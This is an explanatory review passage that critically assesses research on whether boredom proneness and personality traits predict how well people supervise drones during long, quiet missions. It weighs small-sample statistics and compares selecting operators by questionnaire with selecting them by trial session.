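Mkrtchyan and colleagues put the average American boredom proneness score at about 10.5 and treat scores below 5 as very low and above 15 as very high. These figures come from a 2002 book by Richard Winter, so they are best read as a rough guide.

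A low boredom proneness score doesn't necessarily indicate a good drone supervisor. Someone who is easily amused scores low, but may happily spend an hour reading a novel on a spare control-room monitor. People with high scores may also respond to boredom in different ways. *The Boredom-ADHD Nexus*, a review of research on boredom and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), describes boredom as a push to leave an unsatisfying activity for a more meaningful one. On that account, a bored operator might turn to email, which would raise distraction, or start marking new places to search, which would raise utilization. High boredom proneness could therefore accompany good or bad performance, depending on the person.

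### One tendency or several?

Adding up the 28 answers on the Boredom Proneness Scale makes sense only if they all reflect much the same thing. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which they use to find groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Different analyses of the scale have found between two and seven groups. If there are several, two people with a score of 12 may have little in common, since one may hate waiting while the other may feel that their work is beneath them.

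Stephen Vodanovich and colleagues proposed a shorter form with two parts, but researchers who re-examined it concluded that the division probably came from the wording. Some people agree with most statements regardless of content. They will agree both that time drags and that they are easily amused, which raises their score on one set of statements and lowers it on the other. The two sets then seem to measure separate traits even if both measure the same one.

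The same researchers built an eight-item scale in which agreement always indicates boredom proneness. Its items formed a single group, and it related to other measures about as well as the full scale did. None of the drone experiments used it. Kelley and colleagues, who tested soldiers on a map-monitoring task, still used the full 28-item scale in 2020 and described its reliability and validity as consistently strong.

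*The association between boredom and mind-wandering weakens with increasing depressive symptom severity*, however, cites criticism that trait boredom mixes different concepts and that the evidence for its validity is inconsistent. The study measured momentary boredom instead. The two views are partly compatible, because a scale can give a person nearly the same score every time (reliability) without measuring what its name suggests (validity).

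### The link with lapses of attention

There is decent evidence that boredom-prone people have more trouble staying focused on a task. *Boredom proneness and inattention in children with and without ADHD* summarizes several studies of university students in which those who scored higher on boredom proneness reported more lapses of attention in everyday life and made more errors on tests of sustained attention. Parents also rated children with ADHD as more prone to boredom than other children.

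Self-reported everyday lapses are weaker evidence than test errors that boredom-prone people are less attentive. Boredom proneness and everyday lapses are both measured by questionnaire, so people who judge themselves harshly will score high on both, and the scores will correlate even if those people are no less attentive than anyone else. Test errors avoid this problem, but the tests are not much like a quiet drone mission. In a common version, a digit appears about once a second for a few minutes, and people press a key for every digit except one. Errors on this test show whether someone can resist an automatic response, which an operator waiting 20 minutes for a prompt rarely needs to do.

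Boredom-prone people also tend to feel bored more intensely in dull situations, according to *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*. But the trait may not be entirely fixed, since medication appears to reduce boredom proneness in children with ADHD.

### Nine scores from the alert experiment

Mkrtchyan and colleagues gave the scale to the nine students in their experiment with scheduled chimes. Scores averaged 7.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0, and ranged from 4 to 16. They found no significant correlation between these scores and performance, and the best and worst performers had the same level of boredom proneness. They concluded that boredom proneness "was not a major factor" in how participants performed.

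Nine people can't support that conclusion. A correlation r in a sample of n people is tested with

t = r√(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

With nine people, a correlation must be at least about 0.67 in either direction (t beyond ±2.36) to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Links between questionnaires and performance are rarely that strong. If the true correlation were 0.3 in either direction, an experiment with nine people would detect it about one time in nine, and detecting it four times in five would take about 85 people. Even if the nine scores had shown a correlation of zero, the 95 percent confidence interval would have run from −0.66 to 0.66.

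The tie in boredom scores between the best and worst performers adds little evidence because it largely repeats the first result. When all nine people are ranked by performance, the average rank is 5, so the best and worst are each four places from the middle. These two account for 32 of the group's total squared distance of 60. If their boredom scores were identical, their contributions to the correlation would cancel out. Even if the other seven lined up as well as possible, the rank correlation couldn't exceed √(28 ÷ 60), or 0.68, which is roughly what significance requires. A coincidental tie between these two students was therefore enough to make a significant result almost impossible.

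The sample also included few boredom-prone people. The average and standard deviation imply that only one of the nine participants scored above 15. If boredom proneness impairs performance mainly at high scores, the result depends on how that one person did. Performance scores were also bunched near the top, which left little variation for any questionnaire to predict.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues write that with such low boredom scores, it isn't surprising that participants were distracted only 12 percent of the time. This is reasonable, but it compares their group's average with the general population's. They could have tested the idea within the group by correlating boredom proneness with distraction, which is a more direct consequence of boredom than the mission score, but they report only its correlation with performance.

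### The marginal result for conscientiousness

The nine students also completed the NEO-FFI-3, a personality questionnaire that measures neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other unpleasant emotions), extraversion, openness to new experiences, agreeableness and conscientiousness. None of these traits correlated strongly with performance. Conscientiousness came closest, with a marginal correlation in the session without alerts.

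"Marginal" usually means a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, which with nine people implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, positive or negative. If real, a correlation that strong would make the trait a very useful predictor. But five traits and two sessions make ten tests, and if no trait mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.10 about 65 percent of the time. The correlation also didn't appear in the session with alerts, when the same people did the same job.

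The nine students gave the mission their undivided attention 64 percent of the time, even though they scored slightly below the American average for conscientiousness (the difference wasn't significant). Conscientious people would plausibly keep watching a dull screen.

### Scores that nobody collected or reported

The main findings on distraction come from Hart's experiment, but her thesis contains no boredom proneness scores. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues write in the abstract of their later journal article that the findings have implications for personnel selection, but an employer could not use the thesis to select people by boredom proneness. Hart's participants were distracted nearly four times as much as the students in the alert experiment, but without scores for both groups, nobody can tell whether they were also more prone to boredom.

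Thornburg and colleagues had a better opportunity in their reactor experiment. Their 36 participants completed a survey that covered personality, then rated their boredom throughout the session. The published paper gives no results for personality and doesn't relate the boredom ratings to who cleared the alarm. That comparison would be especially useful because it could show whether participants who failed had been more bored beforehand than those who succeeded. The researchers wrote their own rating scales instead of using an established questionnaire, so the ratings are harder to compare with those from other studies. However, *Methodological approaches to boredom and its measurement* notes that simple self-reports of boredom have shown moderate associations with objective measures.

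In the Army experiment, 22 soldiers rated each of the 28 statements from 1 to 7, so total scores could range from 28 to 196. Kelley and colleagues used the total only as a covariate, adjusting for it in the analysis where they found the decline in accuracy at the slow event rate. They argue that controlling for boredom proneness strengthens this finding.

Adjusting for boredom scores can't by itself explain why accuracy fell, because each soldier had one score for the whole session. The scores could help explain the decline only if accuracy fell faster among boredom-prone soldiers, and Kelley and colleagues don't report whether it did.

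In this type of analysis, the test for a decline can apply only to a person whose covariate is zero, unless the researchers first subtract the group's average from everyone's score. Kelley and colleagues don't mention doing this. If they didn't, their p-value applies to a soldier with a score of zero, which is impossible because the scale starts at 28.

### Traits and moods in the two-hour mission

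Wohleber and colleagues had by far the largest sample, 131 students, but they measured general personality traits rather than boredom proneness. Before the two-hour mission with unreliable automation, the students rated how well 40 adjectives described them, which gave scores for the same five broad traits. They also completed a mood questionnaire covering task engagement, distress and worry before training and again after the mission, when they reported how they had felt in the last ten minutes.

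The traits didn't predict performance. The researchers tested 30 correlations between five traits and six performance measures (accuracy, dependence on the automation and neglect, for each of the two image tasks). They found no more significant correlations than the one or two expected by chance. A sample of 131 has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, so this result is much better evidence that the relationship is weak or absent than the study of nine students could provide.

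Mood did better. After taking account of gender, gaming and the automation's reliability, the three mood scores explained another 10 to 12 percent of the variation in neglect of both kinds of image and in accuracy at counting diamonds. Engaged participants left fewer diamond images unopened, and worried ones counted diamonds less accurately. Distressed participants neglected more images in both tasks. (In the table of results, the coefficients for distress have minus signs, which would mean that distressed people neglected fewer images. Wohleber and colleagues describe the opposite in both their results and their discussion, so the signs are probably a mistake.)

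When judging tanks, distressed people tended to be less accurate if the automation's advice was unreliable and more accurate if it was reliable. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that distress disrupts the mental control needed to handle several tasks at once, but that anxious people may compensate with extra effort when the work is easier.

An employer can't use these mood scores to choose staff, because participants gave them after the work. A participant may be distressed because they have just let a dozen images expire. The mood questionnaire from before training would test prediction more fairly, but the researchers used the later one to analyze performance.

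The traits did have some connection with mood. More conscientious people were less distressed (a correlation of −0.35), more neurotic people were more distressed (0.29), and extraverts were slightly less engaged (−0.19). This helps to explain why personality predicted so little. If conscientiousness affects neglect only by reducing distress, and distress has a standardized effect of about 0.25 on neglect, the expected correlation between conscientiousness and neglect is the product:

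−0.35 × 0.25 ≈ −0.09

A study would need nearly a thousand participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Even if the correlation exists, it might be useless for deciding between two applicants.

Personality may matter more in other missions. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lin in which conscientious and agreeable people did better on demanding drone tasks but relied less on the automation. Those sessions lasted an hour, and even the quiet version had six events a minute. Wohleber's participants had a task about every 30 seconds, so they also had few chances to get distracted. A trait that affects what people do with 20 free minutes could go unnoticed in both studies.

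### Choosing by questionnaire or by trial

*Boredom in the Workplace* lists personnel selection among the measures that could reduce boredom, which is a different aim from improving performance. An employer might reasonably want to hire people who will be less miserable on quiet shifts and less likely to leave, even if they find no more targets. Wohleber and colleagues draw a similar distinction, concluding that their results don't support selecting operators by personality but do indicate which people may find the job distressing and quit.

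The evidence for using a questionnaire to predict performance is weak. Boyer found one personality trait among the best predictors in his missile experiment, but his sample was small. An employer could also ask about gaming, but the gaming effect in Hart's experiment is based on ten gamers.

A correlation of 0.2 between boredom proneness and performance is possible on the present evidence. If that were the true figure, an employer who chose between two applicants by their questionnaire scores would pick the better operator about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Applicants would also have more reason than volunteers in an experiment to claim to be patient. Because boredom proneness tends to be higher in people with ADHD, a cut-off would reject them more often than other applicants, including some who would have done the job well, and an employer would need strong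 evidence to justify that.

A long, quiet trial session lets assessors observe applicants' behaviour instead of asking applicants to predict it. Assessors can see whether an applicant keeps checking the mission, the longest time they spend away from it, and how quickly they answer a prompt in the third hour. Such trials are expensive, though, and a badly designed one would be little better than the questionnaire.

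The main difficulty is that luck can hide differences between operators when a mission has few scored events. If a strong operator has an 80 percent chance of destroying each hostile target and a weak one has a 50 percent chance, the strong operator would destroy more targets in only 56 percent of missions with two hostile targets, like Hart's. They would tie in 33 percent, and the weak operator would do better in 11 percent. With 20 scored events, the strong operator would do better about 97 percent of the time. Over four hours, that is one event every 12 minutes, so the session would still be quiet.

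First sessions also make people look more attentive than they are. The students in the alert experiment watched the mission less in their second session, and an applicant who wants the job has even more reason to try hard in the first. A second session would better show how someone works once the interface is familiar, though it would double the cost. An employer could learn much the same by logging response times during real or simulated quiet shifts in a probation period.

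Nobody has yet shown that a person's behaviour in one quiet session predicts their behaviour in the next. Mkrtchyan and colleagues had two sessions from each of their nine students, so they could report whether the students most distracted on the first day were also the most distracted on the second, though nine pairs would give only a rough answer. A proper comparison would have about 85 people complete the eight-item scale and then two four-hour missions on different days. If behaviour in the first mission predicted scores in the second much better than the scale did, an employer would have a reason to pay for a trial mission.
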